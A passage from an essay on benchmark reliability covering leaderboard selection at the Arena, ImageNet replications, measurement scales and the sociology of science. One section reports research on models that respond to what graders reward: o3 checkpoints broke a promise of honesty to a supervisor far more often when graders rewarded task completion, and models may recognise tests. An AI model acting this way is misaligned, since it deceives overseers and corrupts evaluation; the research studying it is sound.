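A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models, and one of them, Maverick, ranked second in the Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena, which runs the Arena, added the standard, downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please voters.

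Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, rejected a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* quotes his response, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early technical problems.

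In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He may not have seen this himself, since The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying he had almost nothing to do with the company's later language models. But Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. None of this supports the rumour about test sets.

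Measuring did not change the standard version of Maverick, and its rank of 32nd may have been accurate. Leaderboard readers had been looking at a measurement of a different version. In Reynolds's terms, the object under test did not match the object that people could use.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a less visible form of selection in the same leaderboard. They examined about two million votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on it before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten. The developers could see how each version scored and did not have to publish the scores of versions they did not release.

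Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score $\hat{s}_j$ includes some luck, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently, and the highest of $N$ scores has usually had good luck:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{s}_j]$$

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about ten. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 identical copies with similar numbers of votes would on average score about two standard deviations above the mean, or about 20 points too high.

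LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena calculates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, an advantage that fades as new votes arrive after release. It also replied that the scores of the identical copies differed only within their margins of error. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who picks the best of many scores gains from differences within the margin of error.

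LMArena's point about the paper's simulation is stronger, because the simulated results depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The simulation shows that selection raises scores, but it is poor evidence of how much.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only certain companies knew they could run several at once. LMArena answered that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle. Some of the researchers behind the paper have a stake in the result because they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Nevertheless, LMArena promised a rule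 that addresses the kind of luck the paper describes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Fresh votes cannot remove a gain that comes from real differences between versions. Two different versions of a larger model submitted by Singh and colleagues scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the gap is not due to luck, visitors do prefer the higher-scoring version. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if visitors' votes reflect what readers of the leaderboard want from a model. With Llama 4, selection and tuning seem to have favoured long answers and emoticons.

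The programmer Simon Willison also objected that private testing hides useful information. With scores for all 27 versions, outsiders would have learned a good deal about how reliably Meta was building good models.

### Systems that respond to the grader

Law schools knew what the magazine counted and acted on that knowledge. A program that classifies digits has no such knowledge, but a language model may have learned a great deal about how people test language models. It may also have learned from experience during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. A model of either kind will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work.

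In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior responds to what it believes graders reward. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then does what its documents said graders reward, the model is responding to the grader.

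The documents had to say that the grader wanted something different from what another party wanted. In early trials, the researchers changed only what a model believed about one party's wishes, and the model tended to assume that other parties wanted the same thing. If a model learns that graders like double quotation marks and starts using them, it may be doing so because it assumes users like them too.

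To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

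| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On several programming tasks, the later versions also sided more often with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied by task. The result concerns unfinished versions in a narrow set of situations. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. That does not explain why the gap widened so much.

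Grading helped produce a system whose behaviour depends on what it has learned about grading. This is the closest software comes to Hacking's looping effects. But the loop runs through training, so a finished model cannot react to its own published score.

The late version breaks the promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other, and both figures are facts about the model whether or not anybody measures them. But it has no single rate of honesty that one test could reveal. Carnap's treatment of "soluble" assumed that putting something in water shows what it would have done on other occasions. An honesty test shows this only if the model would behave the same way when it expects a different kind of grading, or none. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which gives evaluators another reason to check that assumption.

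### Correcting for the thermometer

A defender of the independence claim can reply that physical instruments also disturb what they measure. A cold thermometer cools the water, but nobody concludes that the water had no temperature beforehand. Physicists work out the disturbance and correct for it. Suppose a thermometer at 20°C goes into a small cup of hot water and settles at 52.3°C. If $C_t$ and $C_w$ are the amounts of heat that warm the thermometer and the water by one degree, then the water's original temperature was

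$$T = T_{\text{reading}} + \frac{C_t}{C_w}\,(T_{\text{reading}} - T_{\text{start}})$$

For 10 grams of water, $C_w$ is about 42 joules per degree. If $C_t$ is 10 joules per degree, the correction recovers the water's original temperature of 60°C. The reading was wrong by almost eight degrees.

This is a good reply to the view that reactivity alone refutes the independence claim. A property can still be definite when measuring it disturbs it in a way we understand. The correction works because physicists know how heat moves from the water to the thermometer, can measure the two quantities in the formula separately, and know that publishing the formula won't change how the water behaves.

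Test-set reuse meets these conditions best. Statisticians know how scores leak information, an evaluator can count the submissions, and the guarantees for noisy answers hold even when someone who knows the method tries to cheat. Evaluators can also correct for selective publication if developers disclose how many versions they tested and every score. Without those figures, an evaluator can still collect new votes on the released version, since luck in the old votes doesn't affect the new ones.

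Contamination is harder. The formula for a contaminated score can be solved for the true ability,

$$a = \frac{\text{score} - c}{1 - c}$$

but only somebody who knows $c$ can use it. The company holds the training data and often has a commercial reason to keep it secret. An outsider who suspects contamination would usually do better to write new questions than to guess $c$.

Developers who adapt to what a benchmark rewards can also adapt to a correction. LMArena offers a "style control" setting that statistically separates an answer's content from its length and formatting. With this setting on, the experimental version of Maverick fell from second place to fifth. The standard version was 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and The Decoder notes that the gaps between models were often small, so the ranks exaggerate the difference. But the correction seems to have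 removed only part of the advantage. If style control became the official ranking, developers would have a reason to look for whatever it misses, a problem physicists don't face when they correct a measurement of hot water.

Højmark and colleagues have shown that when a model responds to the grader, researchers can sometimes measure the disturbance, which is the step before correcting it. They had access to the model's training and could create two copies with opposite beliefs. A customer who can only query a finished product cannot do that. A gap of 78 points also does not show how the model would behave in an office where nobody has told it anything about graders.

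The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that evaluators publish a description of the ability they mean to test, along with practice questions, but keep the real questions and the process that generates them secret. Developers then have to prepare more broadly, because they don't know which part of the ability the test will sample. This reduces gaming, but it gives up some of the openness that lets rivals check each other's results on the same day. Outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the questions. FrontierMath's questions were kept by an organization that had taken money from one of the developers it was testing.

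## What stays the same when the test changes

Anyone who distrusts the keeper of a secret test can write another test and see whether the results hold. If other people build a second test from different material and it ranks the same systems in the same order, a leak or a bad answer key in the first test probably didn't produce that order. This may be the best argument for treating benchmark results as objective, and it doesn't require any single test to be correct or free of theory.

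The general idea has two well-known versions in philosophy. Robert Nozick proposed in *Invariances* (2001) that a fact is more objective the wider the range of changes that leave it the same. Observers who move at different speeds disagree about the time between two events, but they agree on a certain combination of time and distance, so that combination is more objective by his standard. In 1981, William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. For example, the physicist Jean Perrin helped convince sceptics that atoms exist by listing more than a dozen ways to calculate how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains, all of which gave roughly the same answer. Wimsatt also warned that methods that share a hidden assumption can agree and all be wrong.

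### ImageNet, built a second time

The simplest change is to repeat a test with new questions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat every step that had produced ImageNet's test pictures. They collected photographs from a similar period on Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, and gave Mechanical Turk workers much the same instructions. They then ran existing systems, without retraining, on 10,000 of the new pictures.

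The best system's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain a difference of about one point. But the order hardly changed. The system that had been first came third, the one that had been fourth came first, and many others kept their places exactly. A straight line describes the relation well, with both accuracies in per cent:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

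A system that scored 80% on the old pictures would score about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 60% would score about 46%, so the better system loses less. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had mostly been fitting their systems to the old test set, which the worst-case bounds on reuse allow. If they had, later systems should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to do this. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might still have caused about the same loss for every system.

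They attribute the fall to the new pictures being slightly harder. They recorded how many workers agreed that a picture showed the class in question, and used this to draw three test sets from the same pool. They removed wrong labels from all three by hand.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
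| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most workers agreed | 93% | +2.1 points |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 14 points, roughly the spread among nearly all the networks that researchers had published since 2012. A statement such as "this system is 83% accurate on ImageNet's classes" therefore means little unless it also specifies how clear the pictures are.

The first row is puzzling, because Recht's team had matched those pictures to the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the problem to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the recorded agreement was partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones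 that land heads each time, the two piles look identical, but the next flips will differ. In the same way, some confusing Flickr pictures got high agreement by luck and were matched to clear ImageNet pictures.

When 40 workers judged each picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the replacements. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from a flaw in the repetition, which weakens the case that the systems had learned the old test. The ranking of the systems held despite this previously unnoticed flaw.

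Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each system has a skill $s$, each picture has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The system's accuracy is then

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose two systems have skills of 1.0 and 0.8 and all pictures are equally hard. With $\mu = 0$, they score 84.1% and 78.8%. With $\mu = 0.4$, they score 72.6% and 65.5%. Both lose over 11 points, the better one loses less, and the order stays the same. In fact, no change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ can reverse the order, because accuracy always rises with $s$. But the model assumes that one number sums up a system's skill, which is what a sceptic would question. Recht and colleagues present it as an illustration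 rather than as the true explanation.

### New classes and retrained networks

Repeating ImageNet with the same classes gives little evidence of how systems would do on other tests. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them to 12 other datasets, including collections of food, cars, aircraft and textures. ImageNet accuracy closely predicted average performance on the new tasks, with a correlation of 0.99 when they retrained only the final layer and 0.96 when they adjusted the whole network.

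Training the same designs from scratch on each new dataset gave a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.86 for the larger datasets, but only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples, which could be due to chance.

The 0.99 correlation also depended on training every network with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the final layer of developers' published networks, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed performance on the other datasets by about as much as replacing the worst network with the best.

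Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, went further and built a dataset to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. A program picked the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine network designs from scratch on this dataset, ranging from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, to designs from the early 2020s.

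Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine networks ranked in the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order they might find, so they could have kept adjusting the training until each network ranked where they expected. To guard against this, they gave every design the same number of training attempts and widened the range of settings only if a network failed to train at all.

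If all orders were equally likely, the rankings of nine designs on ImageNet and ImageNot would match by chance once in 362,880 attempts. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the designs span about a decade and most are far apart in accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs that were popular in public software collections. A design that did well on ImageNet and badly everywhere else would probably not have become popular enough to be included. The experiment can't show which designs researchers would have invented if they had spent the decade working on ImageNot.

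Still, it is remarkable that wrong labels did so little damage to the order. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a test has two possible answers, a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random, and a system's true accuracy is $a$. Its measured accuracy is

$$a_{\text{measured}} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

With 20% of labels wrong, systems with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 74% and 68%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong and the errors don't favour either system. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a stronger theoretical result from Hardt's group. If annotators are unreliable and the aim is to rank systems, collecting one label per item is better than collecting several.

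In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt draws the general conclusion that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Defending benchmarks this way means giving up the published percentages as measurements of how well a system classifies images, and keeping only claims that one system or design does better than another.

### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

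Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that even the ranking often depends on which tests a field happens to adopt. They re-ranked about 55 language systems using smaller sets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes.

They found similar disagreements in other benchmarks. In a vision benchmark with 19 tasks, different methods did best on natural photographs, specialist images and computer-generated scenes. In a set of 46 Atari games, methods ranked differently by mean score than by median score, because programs score far higher than people in a few games, and those scores dominate the mean.

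These findings are compatible with the ImageNot results. The SuperGLUE systems were all strong, and many were variations on one design, so small differences could reorder them. The nine networks in ImageNot were mostly much further apart. When Lucas Beyer's team relabelled ImageNet for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), they found that old and new accuracy were closely related among the weaker half of the systems, but less so among the best. Rankings seem to be stable between generations of systems, but much less so between the current leader and the runner-up, which is unfortunately the kind of difference that researchers and companies often announce.

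Combining tasks by averaging models' places creates another problem, because adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A wins. Then two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67. B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed and the new models rank below B on every task.

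Zhang and Hardt found this sensitivity in real benchmarks, and it increased with the amount of disagreement between tasks. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, the benchmark is perfectly stable, but the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking. People add varied tasks to cover more abilities, so they have to accept some instability. In some cases the disagreement may be orderly enough to limit the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a "single-peaked" structure in results on the knowledge test MMLU, which means one can line up the models so that each task has a top-ranked model and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. When all tasks fit such a pattern, majority votes between pairs of models cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

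### Language models with equal preparation

Hardt says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models. One reason is that models differ in how much they were trained on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may appear superior to another only because it had more of this training.

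Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried Hardt's remedy of giving every model the same practice first. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. To measure agreement between two benchmarks, they used Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. For models as released, the average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. After equal practice it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, went from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks with a method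 that doesn't need a set of practice examples.

After the practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This factor may reflect model size rather than general ability. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Kearns found that factors of this kind are often little more than a stand-in for size. Bigger models usually do better at almost everything, so a comparison across such a wide range of sizes should produce considerable agreement. Repeating the experiment with the largest current models, which are closer to one another, would be more informative.

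People who use a chatbot as released still get the models whose rankings agreed less. Equal practice also removes only one source of disagreement. Another is the software around the models. On ARC-AGI-3, changing that software changed which company's model came first.

### When an average means something

If only the order of systems carries over from one test to another, researchers may not be justified in subtracting or averaging scores. In 1946 S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes we can make to the numbers without losing information.

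| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which is higher | Places in a race |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Which difference is larger, and by what factor | Calendar dates |
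| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | How many times larger | Length |

The representational theory of measurement, which mathematicians and psychologists developed from the 1950s, explains where these limits come from. Numbers measure something if relations between the numbers mirror relations between the things. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives the example of a person who ranks items by preference. We can give preferred items higher numbers, but any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well, so the size of the differences between them means nothing.

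Lengths carry more information because we can lay rods end to end. If $a \circ b$ is the rod we get by joining $a$ and $b$, then $M(a \circ b) = M(a) + M(b)$, so adding lengths corresponds to joining rods. Differences in ability would be meaningful only if we had a similar way to show that the step from one system to a second is as large as the step from the second to a third. Averaging scores across tests also requires this, because a gain on one test can then make up for a loss on another.

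*Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning* (Flach, 2019) applies this to benchmark metrics, treating the pooling of test results like the joining of rods. If two test sets are the same size, the average of a system's two accuracies equals its accuracy on all the items together. So average accuracy has a clear meaning as a count of correct answers.

Other metrics lack this property. The F-score, which researchers use when a system has to find something such as dogs in photographs, is

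$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of dogs found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of dogs missed. Suppose the first test set contains one dog, and the system finds it with no false alarms, for an F-score of 1. The second contains 20 dogs, and the system finds ten and raises 20 false alarms, for an F-score of 0.4. The average is 0.70, but the F-score for all the pictures together is 0.42. Flach calls arithmetic averages of F-scores incoherent for this reason.

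Average accuracy is coherent as a count, but it may still mislead as a measure of ability. Kornblith and colleagues point out that one extra percentage point means different things at 50% and at 99%. A system that goes from 50% to 51% eliminates one in 50 of its errors, while one that goes from 98% to 99% eliminates half of them. They therefore averaged the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. Here are two invented systems on two tests:

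| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average accuracy | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 40% | 69.5% | 2.09 |
| Y | 85% | 55% | 70% | 0.97 |

Y has the higher average accuracy and X has the higher average log-odds, but both scales put X ahead on Test 1 and Y ahead on Test 2. If each test has 100 questions, Y answered 140 correctly and X answered 139. But whether X or Y has more of the ability that both tests are supposed to measure depends on how much X's near-perfect result should count, which can't be determined from the scores.

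Log-odds are not necessarily better, because they are infinite for a perfect score and a single question can change them a lot when the score is near perfect. The single-skill model above could have justified a particular scale, but it does not describe X and Y because it rules out this kind of reversal.

The problem disappears when one system leads on every test. Whatever order-preserving scale $g$ we choose, if $x_i > y_i$ on each test $i$, then

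$$\sum_i g(x_i) > \sum_i g(y_i)$$

and the leader also has the higher average. Stable rankings thus make the choice of scale harmless for deciding who is ahead. The choice matters when tests disagree, which is also when people most want an average to settle the question.

Sometimes the relative sizes of the gaps between systems stay the same, as well as their order. Recht and colleagues found that the straight line relating old accuracies to new ones fitted even better after they converted each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on the bell curve with a share $a$ of the area to its left. On that scale, moving from the old test to the new one multiplies each score by a positive number and adds a constant, which is the kind of change an interval scale allows. If the gap between two systems was twice the gap between another two on the old pictures, it would still be about twice the other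 gap on the new ones.

The ImageNot result is harder to interpret in this way. Salaudeen and Hardt report that relative improvements were also nearly the same on both datasets. This is true of the ratio of accuracies, since the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on each. But the error rate fell by nearly two thirds on ImageNet, from 43% to 15%, and by only one third on ImageNot, from about 60% to 40%. Wrong labels in ImageNot limit how far errors can fall, which explains some of the difference. The networks rank in the same order whether we compare accuracies or error rates, but the size of the improvement depends on which we use.

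### Guiding research and certifying a product

In an essay for the Stanford AIMS Lab, Sanmi Koyejo uses the difference between the order of systems and the level of their scores to explain why critics and defenders of benchmarks so often talk past each other. The order is enough for a benchmark that guides research, but certifying that a system is good enough to use depends on the level. If a buyer requires 80% accuracy, the best system in Recht's study passes on the old ImageNet pictures and fails on the new ones.

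The top-ranked model can also be useless. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best model for predicting which parents would lose a job was barely better than guessing the average.

Koyejo connects the two uses to a distinction the philosopher Michael Scriven drew in 1967 between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are making it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished thing. Mistakes also affect different people in each case. A research team that misreads a benchmark may waste a training run. If an official approves a system that isn't ready, the people harmed usually had no part in the decision. A company can try a product on a small scale first, whereas a regulator often has to decide in advance from standard evidence or step in after something has gone wrong.

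This distinction helps sort the arguments, but stable rankings on ImageNet do not show that benchmarks in general rank systems reliably. Koyejo calls Recht's result a proof of possibility, and notes that the order can change when some developers train towards a test more than others. Ranking systems and predicting how well one will perform also call for different checks. Researchers who want a ranking should see whether the order holds across many different tests. A bank deciding whether to trust a system with its cheques would learn more by labelling a few thousand of its own and measuring the system's error rate on them. That rate might not hold anywhere else, but the bank only needs it to hold for similar cheques.

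### A real property or a shared bias?

Agreement between tests cannot by itself show what the tests have in common. Suppose a system's score on test $k$ is $a + b + e_k$, where $a$ is the ability of interest, $b$ is anything else that all the tests reward, and $e_k$ is particular to one test. If these parts vary independently and $e_k$ varies equally on each test, the correlation between any two tests is

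$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

This can be close to 1 even if $a$ hardly varies. The only way to find out is to use a test that doesn't reward $b$.

ImageNot is good evidence because it removes several candidates for $b$ at once. The ranking of models on it can't come from the habits of ImageNet's human labellers, from ImageNet's many dog breeds, or from weights that the networks had learned on ImageNet. But its pictures come from the web, as do those in all 12 of Kornblith's datasets. People tend to post clear photographs of things they find worth showing, and newer designs might be better at classifying such photographs.

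Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested this on six image datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying diseased cassava leaves, screening eyes for damage from diabetes, and recognising animals photographed by automatic cameras. They adapted 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, to each task. Across that range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the tasks. Among networks above 70%, the advantage nearly vanished on four of the six tasks, where an extra point on ImageNet went with a gain of about 0.05 points or less.

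Fang and colleagues used public competitions to check one possible reason, that the networks had already reached the limit of what anyone could do on these tasks. On the eye-screening task, there was still plenty of room for improvement. More training data, larger images and more varied examples helped considerably, but a deeper network did not. With these changes, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 on the competition's scale and a 152-layer network of the same type scored 0.890, although the deeper one is better on ImageNet. The winning entry, which combined several networks, scored 0.936.

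A shared bias towards web photographs can't be the whole explanation either, because the largest gains came on microscope images of proteins in human cells, which look nothing like web photographs. Each extra point on ImageNet went with a gain of about 0.29 points on these images. The large improvements since AlexNet seem to reflect a real difference in how well designs learn to classify many kinds of images, while many of the smaller, later improvements seem specific to tests like ImageNet. A limited form of the independence claim holds for the large differences, because the order of the designs did not depend on any one test.

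The evidence for language models is less varied. Most of the 24 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used are multiple-choice, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format can predict agreement better than a shared subject does. Format can't explain all of the agreement, because models have to write out their answers to the factual questions in NQ-Open, and its average agreement with the other benchmarks still rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after equal practice. But none of the 24 requires a model to carry out a long piece of work with tools, which is how many people now use these systems.

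## The argument that scientific facts are social products

In the 1970s some sociologists and philosophers began to argue, or seemed to their critics to argue, that scientists first agree on which tests to trust and that this agreement makes a result a fact. On this view, once the relevant experts have settled on a system's score, there is no further question of how good the system really is. Realists hold nearly the opposite view, that when several different tests agree, they have all detected something that was there before anyone tested for it.

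### Bloor's symmetry principle

David Bloor, who had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology, worked at the University of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit. His colleagues Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin had worked in chemistry and genetics. All three wanted to study scientists' beliefs as scientists study anything else, by looking for causes. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, Bloor (1976) set out four rules for this, which he called the strong programme. Explanations should be causal and should cover true beliefs as well as false ones. They should be symmetrical, so that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs", and they should apply to sociology itself.

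Bloor's symmetry rule is aimed at the common habit of citing social or psychological causes only when people reject a view that later succeeds. For example, a historian might write that MIT's experts scorned statistical speech recognition out of professional pride, while BBN's engineers adopted it because it worked. Bloor would ask how both groups had trained, what they had seen the programs do, and what they stood to gain. "It worked" can't be the whole explanation, since it worked just as well for the people who rejected it.

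In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor points out that symmetry, as a rule about true and false beliefs, presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. Critics often take it to mean that all beliefs are equally good, a reading he calls a fantasy. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that sociology has no monopoly on causes, but this is compatible with the strong programme, since Bloor did not say that all causes are social. If BBN's engineers changed their minds because they saw lower error rates, the error rates were a cause of their belief.

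Bloor also wanted symmetry between rational and irrational beliefs, which is harder to defend than symmetry between true and false ones. The philosopher Paul Boghossian separated the two in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). A doctor who reasons well from a misleading blood test reaches a false belief in much the same way that a colleague with an accurate test reaches a true one. But a doctor who trusts a drug because of its trial results has a different kind of reason from one who trusts it because the manufacturer pays for conferences, and an explanation that ignored this difference would leave out something important.

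### Latour and Woolgar in the laboratory

Bruno Latour spent about two years in the 1970s at the Salk Institute in California, observing biologists as an anthropologist would. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Steve Woolgar described the laboratory as a place whose main product was writing. Instruments turned samples into curves and numbers, and the scientists turned these into papers. A new claim usually appeared with qualifications, such as who had made it and how. If other scientists accepted it, they dropped the qualifications one by one, until the claim appeared in textbooks without attribution or was assumed without being stated.

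Latour and Woolgar's main example was TRF, a hormone from the brain that acts on the pituitary gland. For years, rival laboratories disagreed about what it was made of. In 1969 they settled on a chain of three amino acids, and other biologists soon used TRF as a tool without thinking about the dispute. Latour and Woolgar concluded that the "out-there-ness" of facts is a consequence of scientific work rather than its cause.

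The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking defended a modest reading of this remark. On his reading, once someone has listed all the evidence that made people believe in the big bang, adding "and it really happened" explains nothing more. This seems right as a point about explanation, but it doesn't weaken the evidence itself. Chemists made the proposed chain in the laboratory, and it acted on the pituitary as the natural hormone did, a result that agreement among biologists could not have guaranteed.

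Researchers drop the qualifications from benchmark scores in a similar way. They first report that a system matched 99.87% of MNIST's labels, then that it reads digits with 99.87% accuracy, and eventually that the problem is solved. Each step leaves out something about how the number was produced. A critic still has to show that leaving it out was a mistake, for instance by finding ordinary handwritten digits that the system can't read.

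### Feyerabend against fixed method

Paul Feyerabend attacked the idea that science owes its success to a method. In *Against Method* (1975), he argued that scientists have broken every proposed rule at some point, and that progress sometimes depended on their doing so. Galileo was his main example. Opponents of Copernicus said that if the earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would land some way behind the tower, but it lands at the foot. Galileo replied that the stone shares the earth's motion, so nobody can see that part of its path. In Feyerabend's view, Galileo was replacing the accepted account of what people observe to rescue a theory that seemed refuted. Galileo also relied on a telescope without a good theory of why it should work for the sky, and some scholars who looked through it could not see what he described.

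Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" was partly a joke. He said it was the only rule left for someone who looked closely at history and still insisted on a universal one. His examples support the narrower conclusion that no rule is worth following in every case, but not that all methods are equally good. Galileo had reasons to trust the telescope, because the spots of light near Jupiter moved and disappeared as moons would, and a faulty lens was unlikely to produce that pattern.

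In machine learning, the argument applies to the "iron rule" that a new method must beat the best existing score. Researchers who kept working on neural networks for translation broke this rule, but they didn't need to reject the scoring itself, which eventually helped to vindicate them. Feyerabend's argument is a good reason to let some researchers ignore a leaderboard for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt its scores.

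### A detector nobody could check

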